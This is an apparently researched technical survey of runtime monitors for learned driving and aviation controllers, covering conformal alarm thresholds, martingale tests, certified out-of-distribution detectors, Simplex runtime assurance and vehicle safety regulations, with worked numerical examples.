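Patel and colleagues say learned systems need monitoring partly because they are vulnerable to attack, but their monitors are also neural networks and share that vulnerability. Deceiving both the controller and the monitor may be harder than deceiving the controller alone. How much harder needs to be tested, particularly when both networks receive the same camera image. Probability density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, and Le Lan and Dinh warn that malicious people could exploit this to change a detector's results without touching the trained model. Certified detectors come with a proof that limits the effect of certain changes to the input, but the guarantee doesn't extend to other changes.

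An attacker can also influence what a monitor accepts by altering the recordings from which it learns what is normal. If the controller learned from the same recordings, a single intrusion affects both networks. Keeping the monitor's data separate, and documenting where they came from and who had access to them, protects against this and may also reduce the accidental errors that the two networks share.

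## What can be guaranteed about the alarm itself?

Designers can put an upper limit on a learned monitor's false-alarm rate using only normal recordings, however poor the monitor's score is. To put one on the miss rate, they need examples of the failures the monitor should catch. Both limits hold only on average, and only if future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Certified detectors instead provide a proof that covers every image within a very small distance of a given one.

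### Setting a threshold by rank

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold from the ranks of scores on normal cases that the designers kept out of training. It has three steps:

1. The monitor scores n held-out normal cases.
2. For a new case, it counts the held-out scores that are at least as high and computes a p-value, p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
3. It raises an alarm if p is at most ε, the false-alarm rate that the designers will accept.

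Suppose n is 99 and ε is 0.01. If three held-out scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 0.04 and there is no alarm. The alarm is triggered only if the new score is higher than all 99, which makes p 0.01.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 99 held-out cases and the new one is equally likely. A new normal case then has the same chance of taking each of the 100 ranks, so it ranks highest with a probability of at most 1 in 100. In general, an alarm requires one of the top ε(n + 1) ranks, and a normal case falls there with a probability of at most ε. Ties only raise the p-value, so they cannot add false alarms.

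This proof does not depend on how the monitor computes its score, so it holds for a reconstruction error and for an EBGAN's energy, whose scale changes with the margin. It also holds for a useless score. If adversarial training has left the discriminator giving every input the same score, every held-out score ties with the new one and p is always 1, so the monitor satisfies the guarantee but never raises an alarm, even when there is a fault.

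With 99 held-out cases, p can't fall below 0.01, so a monitor with ε set to 0.001 would never raise an alarm. It would need at least 999 cases. The limit on the false-alarm rate is also an average over all the held-out sets the designers might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. With ε set to 0.01 and 99 independent cases, there is about a 13.5% chance (0.98⁹⁹) that every score falls below the level that 2% of normal cases exceed, which would put the monitor's real false-alarm rate above 2%.

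### From one image to a whole drive

Even at 10 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per image means 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour requires an ε of 1/36,000 and at least 35,999 held-out images, or about an hour of normal driving. Reducing it to one per 1,000 hours requires about 1,000 hours of held-out normal driving.

A low false-alarm rate per reading is more useful when readings are infrequent. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports a conformal threshold that gives about one false alarm every three hours in an example with one reading every ten seconds. At 10 images a second, the same rate per reading would give more than 30 false alarms an hour.

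Designers can instead apply the guarantee to whole drives. The monitor records the highest score in each of 99 normal drives and raises an alarm in a new drive only if a score exceeds all 99 of these scores. At most 1% of normal drives then contain a false alarm, however many images they have. Only the drives have to be exchangeable, so the images within a drive may depend on one another. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* gives a guarantee of this kind for robots, with a threshold that changes during an attempt because normal scores do too. But a threshold set this way may be too high to detect many anomalies.

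### Adding up evidence over time

Several strange images in a row are stronger evidence of a problem than one. Cai and Koutsoukos combine p-values with a martingale, which is like the money of a gambler who bets that the p-values will be small. It starts at 1, and each p-value p multiplies it by a · p^(a−1), where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p.

| p-value | Factor |
|---|---|
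| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

If the p-values of normal data are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1 and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the money in such a game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the money reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over its whole life. It can still react quickly at the start, because the money reaches 125 if the first three p-values are 0.01.

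The monitor reacts much more slowly later in a drive. On normal data, the money typically shrinks by about 18% per image. After 1,000 normal images, less than two minutes of driving, the money would need about 120 p-values of 0.01 in a row, or 12 seconds, to reach 100. Averaging the money over many values of a, as Cai and Koutsoukos do, reduces this delay. Designers can also reset the money regularly or count only recent images, but Ville's limit then no longer covers the whole time the monitor runs.

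### Tests with rain and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors in 2020. The first makes N near-copies of the current image with a variational autoencoder, computes a p-value from each copy's reconstruction error, and combines them into a martingale value M. It then keeps a running total,

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log M(t−1) − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance δ stops the total from creeping up during normal driving. The other detector, called SVDD (support vector data description), trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point. Its score is the distance from that point, and it combines the p-values of the last N images.

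In the main test, a simulated car approached a stopped car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour. A network estimated the distance from camera images, and a second network controlled the brakes. The training images had little or no rain. In 92 of the 200 test runs, the rain grew heavier than in any training image. The table gives the range over two threshold settings for each N.

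| Detector | N | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay (seconds) | Typical computing time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 to 2 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 19 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 37 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 to 2 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 75 |
| SVDD | 5 | 1 to 2 | 0.76 to 1.04 | 2 |
| SVDD | 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.72 to 0.89 | 2 |
| SVDD | 20 | 0 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 2 |

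Both detectors caught all 92 runs with heavy rain. The detection delay starts when the rain exceeds the training range, which was usually before the distance estimate became dangerous. Cai and Koutsoukos describe both detectors as fast enough for real-time use, but the autoencoder with 20 copies needs 75 milliseconds and the braking system takes a new image every 50 milliseconds.

The false-alarm counts are low but cover little driving. Each run lasted about seven seconds, so 108 normal runs total less than 13 minutes. Zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 2.7% per run, or about 14 an hour. The counts also don't test the theoretical limit, because Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay. They don't describe separate runs for that search, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

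In another test, black lines painted on the road misled a network that steers from camera images. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 attacked runs, 69 of which ended in a crash. It could not tell the crashes from the 36 harmless runs, and Cai and Koutsoukos left that distinction to future work. They gave no false-alarm count for this test.

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) adds a test on recordings from a real Ford vehicle. The detectors were trained on a cloudy motorway drive, and a sunny residential drive served as the unfamiliar condition. They raised no false alarms in 50 normal 20-second sequences and missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar ones. The average delay was between 1.4 and 2.3 seconds.

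The anomaly score was also tested with more weight on the parts of the image that most influenced the controller. In the braking test, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign poorly, which raised its score even though the sign did not affect the distance estimate. The weighting reduced this effect, but it also delayed the autoencoder's alarms in heavy rain by about four images on average, partly because a small excess of rain barely changed the distance estimate.

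### When images depend on one another

Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so their scores tend to be similar. If a road sign raises the score of one normal image, it probably raises the scores of the next ten as well, and the gambler in effect wins the same bet ten times.

The 2020 paper treated the p-values of the near-copies as independent and evenly spread. The 2022 paper notes that they are neither, because all the copies come from one image. For the other detector, Cai and Koutsoukos used a window of at least ten images because the correlation between scores fell below 0.1 for images more than nine apart. But neighbouring images in a longer window are still just as dependent. Ville's limit therefore applies to neither detector, and the evidence for their low false-alarm rates comes from the tests.

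Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how badly dependence between scores can break the limit on false alarms. They studied forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic. Each forecast covers 96 time steps and a new one starts at every step, so consecutive scores share 95 of their 96 values. In a simulation where nothing abnormal happened, they ran a textbook martingale that should raise an alarm in at most 5% of runs, or 3 of 60. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when every score used fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped.

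Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee in this simulation, as long as the forecasting model did not change. On real data, it cut the share of sequences with an alarm from 63–67% to about 3–4%, although Han and colleagues caution that this does not prove the limit holds there. In a car, the same remedy would delay the alarm. If scores stay related for ten seconds, the monitor gets one usable score every ten seconds, and collecting three small p-values takes at least 20 seconds.

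### When conditions change

Exchangeability also fails if driving conditions differ from those in the held-out recordings. Suppose all 99 held-out images show dry roads, but 5% of the car's driving is now in rain, which pushes every score above the threshold and keeps the alarm on. The overall rate of alarms on normal driving then rises from 1% to about 6%. The alarms in rain are false only if the controller can cope with rain.

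*WATCH* (2025) adapts martingale tests to mild changes of this kind while still raising an alarm for severe ones. It uses weighted p-values, which count some held-out cases more than others. Suppose the held-out set contains 90 dry images and 9 rainy ones, and rain has since increased from 10% of driving to 50%. A new rainy image scores higher than all the held-out images except three rainy ones. The ordinary p-value is (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04, which would trigger an alarm with ε set to 0.05. To match the new conditions, each rainy image gets a weight of 5 and each dry one a weight of 0.56. The weighted p-value is (5 + 15)/100 = 0.20, which does not trigger an alarm.

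The weights must be chosen or estimated, and no weighting can account for snow if the held-out set contains no examples of it. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) adjusts anomaly scores to the data without retraining the underlying model, for use in industrial monitoring.

Adaptation can also hide a fault. In their forecasting tests, Han and colleagues found that a model that kept learning adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal again. The errors of an unchanged copy stayed high, so a later check could still find the change. A car's monitor that adapts to new conditions could come to treat a slowly failing camera as normal, and keeping an unchanged copy for comparison would guard against this.

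### Limiting the misses

The guarantees so far limit only false alarms. A monitor whose score is random noise can meet a 1% limit on false alarms exactly, but it then misses 99% of faults. This failure can't be detected from recordings of normal operation, as the learnability results suggest.

Designers can guarantee a limit on misses when they have examples of failure. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, compare a new case with held-out unsafe cases instead of normal ones. In their main example, a driver-warning system, a model forecasts where other road users will go. The score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, with more weight on those in the car's direction of travel. A situation counts as unsafe if the same measure, calculated from what actually happened, falls below a threshold the designers choose.

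The system stays silent only if the new case looks safer than nearly all of the unsafe examples. With m unsafe examples and a setting of ε, the miss rate is at most

ε + 1/(m + 1)

The proof again uses ranks. If the new case is unsafe, it is equally likely to take any rank among the unsafe cases, so it seldom looks safer than nearly all of them. With 49 examples and ε = 0.03, the limit is 0.03 + 0.02 = 5%, and the system stays silent only when the new case looks safer than at least 48 of the 49 examples.

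Luo and colleagues recommend collecting about 30 unsafe examples to limit misses to 5% of unsafe cases. Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed detector misses fewer than 5% would require it to catch 59 unsafe cases in a row. Their method needs fewer examples because its guarantee is weaker. The limit holds on average over the examples that the designers might have collected, and it does not prevent misses from occurring together, so one foggy morning could produce many across a fleet. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet.

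Tests of the method on two sets of real driving recordings, each with roughly 50 to 70 unsafe examples, used one trajectory per scene to keep the cases exchangeable. The miss rate stayed within the limit, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. With ε at 0.05 in a harder test with a robot gripper, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. Raising ε to 0.10 changed these rates to 10% and 4%.

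When Luo and colleagues replaced the gripper's score with random noise, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but 90% to 95% of successful grasps triggered an alarm. A guarantee on misses, like one on false alarms, is therefore not evidence of a good score. Having too few unsafe examples also causes many false alarms. For methods that use only the order of the scores, Luo and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + m)ε when the miss rate must stay below ε, where m is the number of unsafe examples. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% limit, at least half of all safe cases trigger an alarm, even if the score is perfect.

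The method sets its threshold using only unsafe examples, so designers can collect them deliberately, without matching how often they occur on the road. But the examples must be the same kind of unsafe case that the monitor will face in use. The crashes that Patel and colleagues staged would not qualify, because a human driver's deliberate errors are not exchangeable with the controller's mistakes.

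### Certified detectors

Neither conformal limit holds against an attacker, because an attacker does not pick cases at random. A certified detector's proof still holds if the attacker's changes to the image are small enough.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) deals with image classifiers, which give a probability for each class they know. Low probabilities for all classes suggest that the image is unfamiliar. An attacker could slightly alter an unfamiliar image so that the classifier becomes confident and the monitor raises no alarm. The paper's certificate is an upper limit on the confidence that any such change can produce.

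The proof uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with a range and computes the resulting range in every layer. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.50 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.01. A unit that computes 2 × (first pixel) − (second pixel) normally outputs 0.70. Its highest possible output is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73, and its lowest is 0.67. Each layer's ranges are the input to the next layer, until the last layer gives a range for the final confidence.

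The ranges always contain the true value but are often too wide. If a later unit subtracts two identical copies of this output, the true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.06 to 0.06 because it treats the copies as if they could vary independently. This extra width accumulates from layer to layer. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the upper limit on its confidence low for a large collection of unrelated images.

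In one example, a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles received a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of them. The certificate shows that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can raise the classifier's confidence above 22.7%, where 10% would mean complete uncertainty. Changes of 0.01 are hardly visible. The distance used in training was 0.01 for colour photographs, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.3 for handwritten digits, which are much simpler images.

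Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, note that the earlier method works only with fairly shallow networks and reached about 91% accuracy on those colour photographs, far below the best classifiers. They separated the two tasks. An ordinary network classifies the image, and a smaller certified discriminator estimates the probability that the image is familiar. This discriminator learns from a fixed collection of unfamiliar images, without a generator. If d is the highest probability it can give within the certified distance, the combined confidence for K classes is at most

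1/K + d · (K − 1)/K

With ten classes and d = 0.2, the limit is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, or 28%. The classifier can be any size, because the proof involves only the discriminator.

The certificate covers unfamiliar images but not normal ones. Meinke and colleagues chose this because protecting normal images as well tends to reduce accuracy. An attacker might therefore still cause false alarms by slightly altering normal images. The certificate is also not useful for an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts even without an attack.

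Detectors without a proven guarantee can do better in practice. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that certified detectors could not yet compete with adversarially trained ones at a distance of 8/255, or about 0.03. "Adversarially trained" here means trained on deliberately altered images, not against a generator. But a detector that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Meinke and colleagues broke two published defences with attacks better suited to them.

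Most of what goes wrong on a road changes the image by far more than these certified distances. If a camera shifts sideways by one pixel, a pixel's value at the edge of a lane marking can fall from 0.9 to 0.3, a change 60 times the certified distance of 0.01 for colour photographs. Rain, fog and a black line across the road also change many pixels by far more than this distance.

These certificates also apply only to images. Certifying a command monitor would require bounds on the controller's output as well, because both networks receive the altered image. Suppose the controller's steering command is 0 (straight ahead), the monitor predicts 0.17, and the alarm is raised when the two differ by more than 0.1. If interval bounds prove that small changes to the image keep the command between −0.02 and 0.02 and the prediction between 0.15 and 0.19, the two always differ by at least 0.13, so no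 such change can suppress the alarm. This guarantee doesn't help when both networks make the same mistake on the unaltered image, because no alarm is raised in the first place.

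## What does a safety guarantee need beyond a detector?

A safety guarantee covers the whole vehicle, so it needs an alarm that comes in time, a working switch to a fallback controller, and a fallback controller that can still bring the vehicle to a safe state. Engineers can prove such a guarantee if they have a reliable model of how the vehicle moves and know where the obstacles are. A learned detector can't replace this proof, but it can warn that the perception system may be wrong about the obstacles.

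### From the first strange image to a standstill

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) towards an obstacle that its controller does not respond to. The monitor needs half a second of images to raise an alarm, the switch to the fallback controller takes 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared.

| Stage | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
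| Alarm window | 15 × 0.5 | 7.5 m |
| Switch | 15 × 0.2 | 3 m |
| Braking | 15² / (2 × 6) | 18.75 m |
| Total | | 29.25 m |

The alarm window must therefore start at least 29.25 metres before the obstacle. If it starts at 25 metres, the car still hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. A test that only counted alarms would pass the monitor here, because it did raise an alarm.

The distance grows quickly with speed and delay. At 30 metres per second, the total is 96 metres. The rain detectors of Cai and Koutsoukos had average delays of up to 2.3 seconds on recordings from a real vehicle. A 2.3-second delay would raise the total at 15 metres per second to 56.25 metres. A guarantee has to hold for the slowest alarm, so an average delay is not enough to support one.

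A good monitor can't make up for a weak fallback controller. Suppose the alarm comes in time for 99% of the main controller's failures, the switch to the fallback works in 99.9% of those cases, and the fallback reaches a safe state 90% of the time when it takes over. The vehicle then survives 89% of the failures, and a perfect monitor would raise this only to 90%.

### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance places a safety mechanism between a controller and the actuators. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a mechanism that lets the controller's commands through while they are safe and otherwise modifies or replaces them. The Simplex architecture, one form of runtime assurance, combines an untrusted controller, a verified fallback controller, and a rule for switching control of the vehicle between them. *An Empirical Analysis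 of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

Engineers derive the switching rule from a model of the vehicle. The rule must do more than check that the vehicle has not yet crashed. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest braking, the car is safe only if

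v² ≤ 2ad

Before each command takes effect, the rule predicts where the car will be one step later. It accepts the command if the car would still be safe there, and otherwise the fallback controller brakes. For example, suppose the car is 20.3 metres from the wall at 15 metres per second, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the switch takes no time.

| Command | Distance after one step | Speed after one step | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
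|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 18.80 m | 15.0 m/s | 18.75 m | Accept |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 18.79 m | 15.2 m/s | 19.25 m | Brake instead |

The proof of safety uses three facts: the car starts in a safe state, every accepted command leads to another safe state, and full braking from a safe state always stops the car before the wall. The car therefore never hits the wall. The proof makes no assumption about the controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof.

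Most vehicles need a more complex rule than a single inequality. The mechanism can simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the rule computes every position the car could reach in the near future. It switches to the fallback if any of these positions touches an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

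Even the fallback controller can be a neural network if a trustworthy component checks its plans. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks at run time can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though they occasionally produced unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that in designs of this kind, the vehicle follows the last path that passed the check if the fallback fails to propose a new safe one.

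Designers must also decide when the neural controller gets control back. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's version can switch back, and it retrains the neural controller after that controller produces a potentially unsafe command.

Runtime assurance has already saved lives in fighter jets. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system predicts the path of this recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, so it works without a learned score.

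Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's requirements were deliberately ranked: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The designers counted a recovery as a nuisance if it started more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

The guarantee also depends on how accurate the model is. If a wet road halves the car's braking from 6 to 3 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 15 metres per second doubles from 18.75 to 37.5 metres, and a car following the rule in the example would brake far too late. Designers can assume the weaker braking everywhere, but the car will then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

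### What a learned score lacks, and what it can add

A learned score can't replace the switching rule because a low score doesn't imply that the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a camera shows a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead on a familiar road. At 15 metres per second the car can stop in time, but at 25 it needs 52 metres for braking alone. The image is the same at both speeds, so a detector that scores single images gives the same score. Adding speed to the input wouldn't be enough, because the detector would learn which speeds are usual with such an image, not which ones leave room to stop.

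A safety proof requires every accepted command to lead to a safe state, so it no longer holds if a detector's score decides which commands to accept. Conformal calibration can limit how often a detector accepts dangerous cases, but any limit above zero still allows some of them.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that the decision to switch should rest on verified conditions and other evidence from the system's design and testing, not on a standalone confidence score or anomaly detector. Testing can help set a threshold, but they consider the result empirical evidence rather than a formal guarantee.

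The switching rule has its own weakness because it depends on an outside source for the distance d. The wall in the example has a known position, and the F-16 carries a terrain map. On a public road, a neural network usually estimates where other road users are. If the network misses a pedestrian, the rule calculates that the car can continue, which is correct given its input. Zheng and colleagues use the same example to show that formally correct reasoning can start from wrong information about the world.

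No equation describes every image that contains a pedestrian, so engineers can't derive a rule for checking perception as they can for braking. A learned detector can partly substitute for such a rule by recognising some images that differ from the perception network's training images.

The detector's alarm can make the car slow down instead of triggering an emergency stop. Suppose the perception network reports 60 metres of clear road, and the switching rule relies on all 60 when the anomaly score is low but only 30 when it is high. If switching takes 0.2 seconds and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop within the distance relied on from about 92 kilometres an hour when the score is low and about 64 when it is high.

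In this design, a false alarm causes some delay, but if the detector misses a bad image, the rule still uses the wrong distance. The guarantee therefore still depends on correct perception, although the detector may make such errors less frequent. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar gradual response. As uncertainty grows, their system first tightens the limits on the controller, then blocks individual commands, and finally transfers control to the fallback.

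### Learning hazards from reachability analysis

A learned monitor can come closer to a switching rule if it learns which images lead to danger instead of which ones are unusual. Gupta and colleagues did this for their simulated taxiing aircraft with reachability analysis, which works out all the states from which a system will enter a set of failures. The analysis supplied the labels for their classifier's training images in two steps:

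1. A flight simulator renders the wing camera's image for every position and heading on a grid, and the vision-based controller gives a command for each image.
2. A model of the aircraft's motion at 5 metres per second predicts where these commands lead over the next eight seconds.

The second step calculates a value for each state x:

V(x) = min l(path from x)

Here l is the aircraft's distance to the edge of the runway, which becomes negative once the aircraft crosses the edge, and the minimum is over the eight seconds. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft reaches or crosses the edge, and the image gets the label "unsafe". Gupta and colleagues repeated the calculation for 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud, without having to label any images by hand.

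In new conditions, the classifier labelled 90% to 98% of all images correctly. It often flagged images in which the controller mistook runway markings for the centreline. It also flagged an image near the runway's edge by day but not the same view at night, because the runway lights helped the controller estimate its position. Training a detector only to find unusual images would not encourage it to learn this difference.

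Reachability analysis is useful for a safety guarantee because it uses the aircraft's exact position and covers the whole grid, though its results still depend on the simulator and the model of motion. The classifier loses much of this advantage because it receives only an image, and its error rate on a new runway has no guaranteed upper limit. It is also least reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where errors matter most for a switching rule.

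The labels also differ from a Simplex rule in that they record whether the aircraft will leave the runway if the vision-based controller keeps steering. A Simplex rule has to determine whether the fallback can still prevent this. An aircraft half a second from the edge may be correctly labeled "unsafe" when it is already too late to stop.

The fallback in this experiment braked very slowly, reducing the aircraft's speed by only 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. At 25 images a second, that is a deceleration of 0.25 metres per second squared, so stopping from 5 metres per second would take 20 seconds and 50 metres. This may explain why most of the failures remained. Firmer braking might have prevented more of them with the same classifier, but Gupta and colleagues left designing a better fallback to future work.

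Retraining the controller can make its monitor out of date. In a preliminary test by Gupta and colleagues, further training on the unsafe images made the controller succeed from some states where it had failed. The old labels are then wrong for those states, so the designers have to repeat the analysis and retrain the monitor.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned anomaly detector with several other safeguards. The design monitors a car's perception system, which lists the type, position and orientation of each surrounding object.

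Several different neural networks produce such lists at the same time. A component called the Function Monitor compares the lists within a "Safe Zone" around the car. The zone's size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Ignoring objects outside this zone avoids many unnecessary alarms. If one network's description of an object differs too much from the others', a voting mechanism excludes that network.

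Voting doesn't help if all the networks make the same mistake. An Anomaly Monitor therefore checks whether the camera image contains anything unlike the training data. If it does, the car is meant to switch to a second perception path that uses no neural networks. This path groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

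Remote operators handle problems that the car can't resolve. They receive its camera and lidar data and can change its driving mode, order an emergency stop or drive it remotely. If necessary, they can send someone to the car.

Aslam and colleagues name two kinds of model for the Anomaly Monitor, autoencoders and GAN-based models such as GANomaly, but do not specify which one ran in the test car. The choice matters because their reference for GANomaly is a study in which Habib and colleagues tried it for an earlier version of the same monitor and found that it failed on driving scenes. Two of Habib's co-authors also worked on the new design. The reported detection would be easier to reconcile with that failure if the test car ran an autoencoder or a substantially changed GAN.

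The tests took place in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3.

| Part of the design | What the tests covered |
|---|---|
| Function Monitor | Two networks that disagreed about a poster of a car |
| Anomaly Monitor | A person lying on the road, before and after retraining |
| Emergency stop | Triggered by each monitor |
| Switch to the path without neural networks | Not tested |
| Remote operators | Their interface displayed the data |

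In the first test, a box with a poster of a car stood in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. Stopping was sensible because a vote between only two networks could show that they disagreed but not which one was right.

In the second test, a person lay in the car's path. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception network on the recorded scene. On the next encounter, the retrained network recognised a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or stopped the car.

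They present this as evidence that the system improves with experience. But the person was in just as much danger the second time, even though the scene no longer counted as an anomaly. The car's ordinary planning system would now have to stop the car for the recognised pedestrian, and the test did not examine whether it would. The test also used the same kind of scene for retraining and evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the network would recognise other people lying on other roads.

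The evaluation was qualitative and reported no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors separately and acknowledge that they have not yet validated the switch to the other perception path. That path may also have trouble with the scene from the second test, since a person lying down does not look much like an upright cylinder. It might still detect the person as an obstacle, which would be enough for braking.

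### What standards and regulations require

ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, covers runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe its first edition as the first ASTM standard on the subject and a possible near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. The standard builds on the Simplex architecture and allows several fallback functions, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding other aircraft. The second edition also allows mechanisms that modify commands without switching controllers. With this approach, most of the verification is done on the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, so the controller does not have to be verified as rigorously.

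Car makers mainly use two international safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a perception system can't interpret a scene. An anomaly detector is most relevant to the second kind.

Aslam and colleagues interpret ISO 26262 as requiring highly automated cars to continue operating safely after a component fails. They object that both standards assume complete requirements, which nobody can write for learned perception. Engineers can require a network to detect pedestrians, but they can't specify what every pedestrian looks like in pixels.

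Two newer documents address more of this problem. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the evaluation of autonomous products. UL 4600 centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

Safety cases are now also part of international vehicle regulation. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to present a safety case and run a safety management system.

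The forum adopted two parallel sets of rules, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation 185. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation required simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle regulations. It also required manufacturers to monitor and report on safety after deployment. This monitoring follows vehicles over their whole life, whereas a runtime monitor has to react in a fraction of a second. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists late changes to UN Regulation 185's requirements for fallbacks and data recording.

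A rule that asks for a safety case gives the manufacturer considerable freedom in how to argue that a vehicle is safe. The manufacturer could presumably include a learned monitor in that argument, but would have to justify how much protection it provides. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the advocacy director of the FIA, the international motoring federation, cautions that the UN regulations are the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

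### Should a learned monitor count in a safety case?

The argument for counting learned monitors in a safety case starts from the difficulty of verifying perception systems. Zheng and colleagues consider full verification of general-purpose AI models a remote prospect, and for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to specify what to verify. A safety case for a car that relies on such models must therefore include statistical evidence. If tests show that a monitor catches many of the perception system's real errors in time, ignoring those results would make the safety case less accurate and discourage manufacturers from adding a useful safeguard.

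The argument for admitting only verified components starts from the very low failure rates that safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues give the commercial aviation benchmark as one event per billion flight hours. If a controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of these failures, one failure goes unhandled every million hours, which is a thousand times the benchmark rate.

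Even the 1% would be hard to establish, because this controller would take about three million hours to produce the 299 failures that a test at 95% confidence requires. Simulation can produce failures faster, but the evidence then depends on how realistic the simulation is. The multiplication also ignores any errors that the controller and the monitor share.

A verified braking rule needs the distance to the obstacle and measurements of how well the brakes work, but it doesn't need failure data from millions of hours of operation. On a road, the distance comes from perception. Using only verified components is therefore practical for an aircraft with a reliable terrain map, but much harder for a car among pedestrians.

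A safety case can include a learned monitor without relying on it completely if the monitor can only make the vehicle more cautious. It could lower the speed limit or request the fallback, but it could not override a verified rule that requires braking. If the monitor misses a failure, the vehicle is no less safe than it would be without the monitor, provided nobody has relaxed another safeguard because of it. The manufacturer would still have to show that false alarms don't create new dangers, such as sudden stops in fast traffic.

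To claim that the monitor reduces the rate of crashes, the manufacturer has to test it on the controller's own failures and count an alarm as a success only if the fallback then brings the vehicle to a safe state. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping verified properties and tested thresholds distinguishable in the design, because they support different parts of the decision to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the controller itself.
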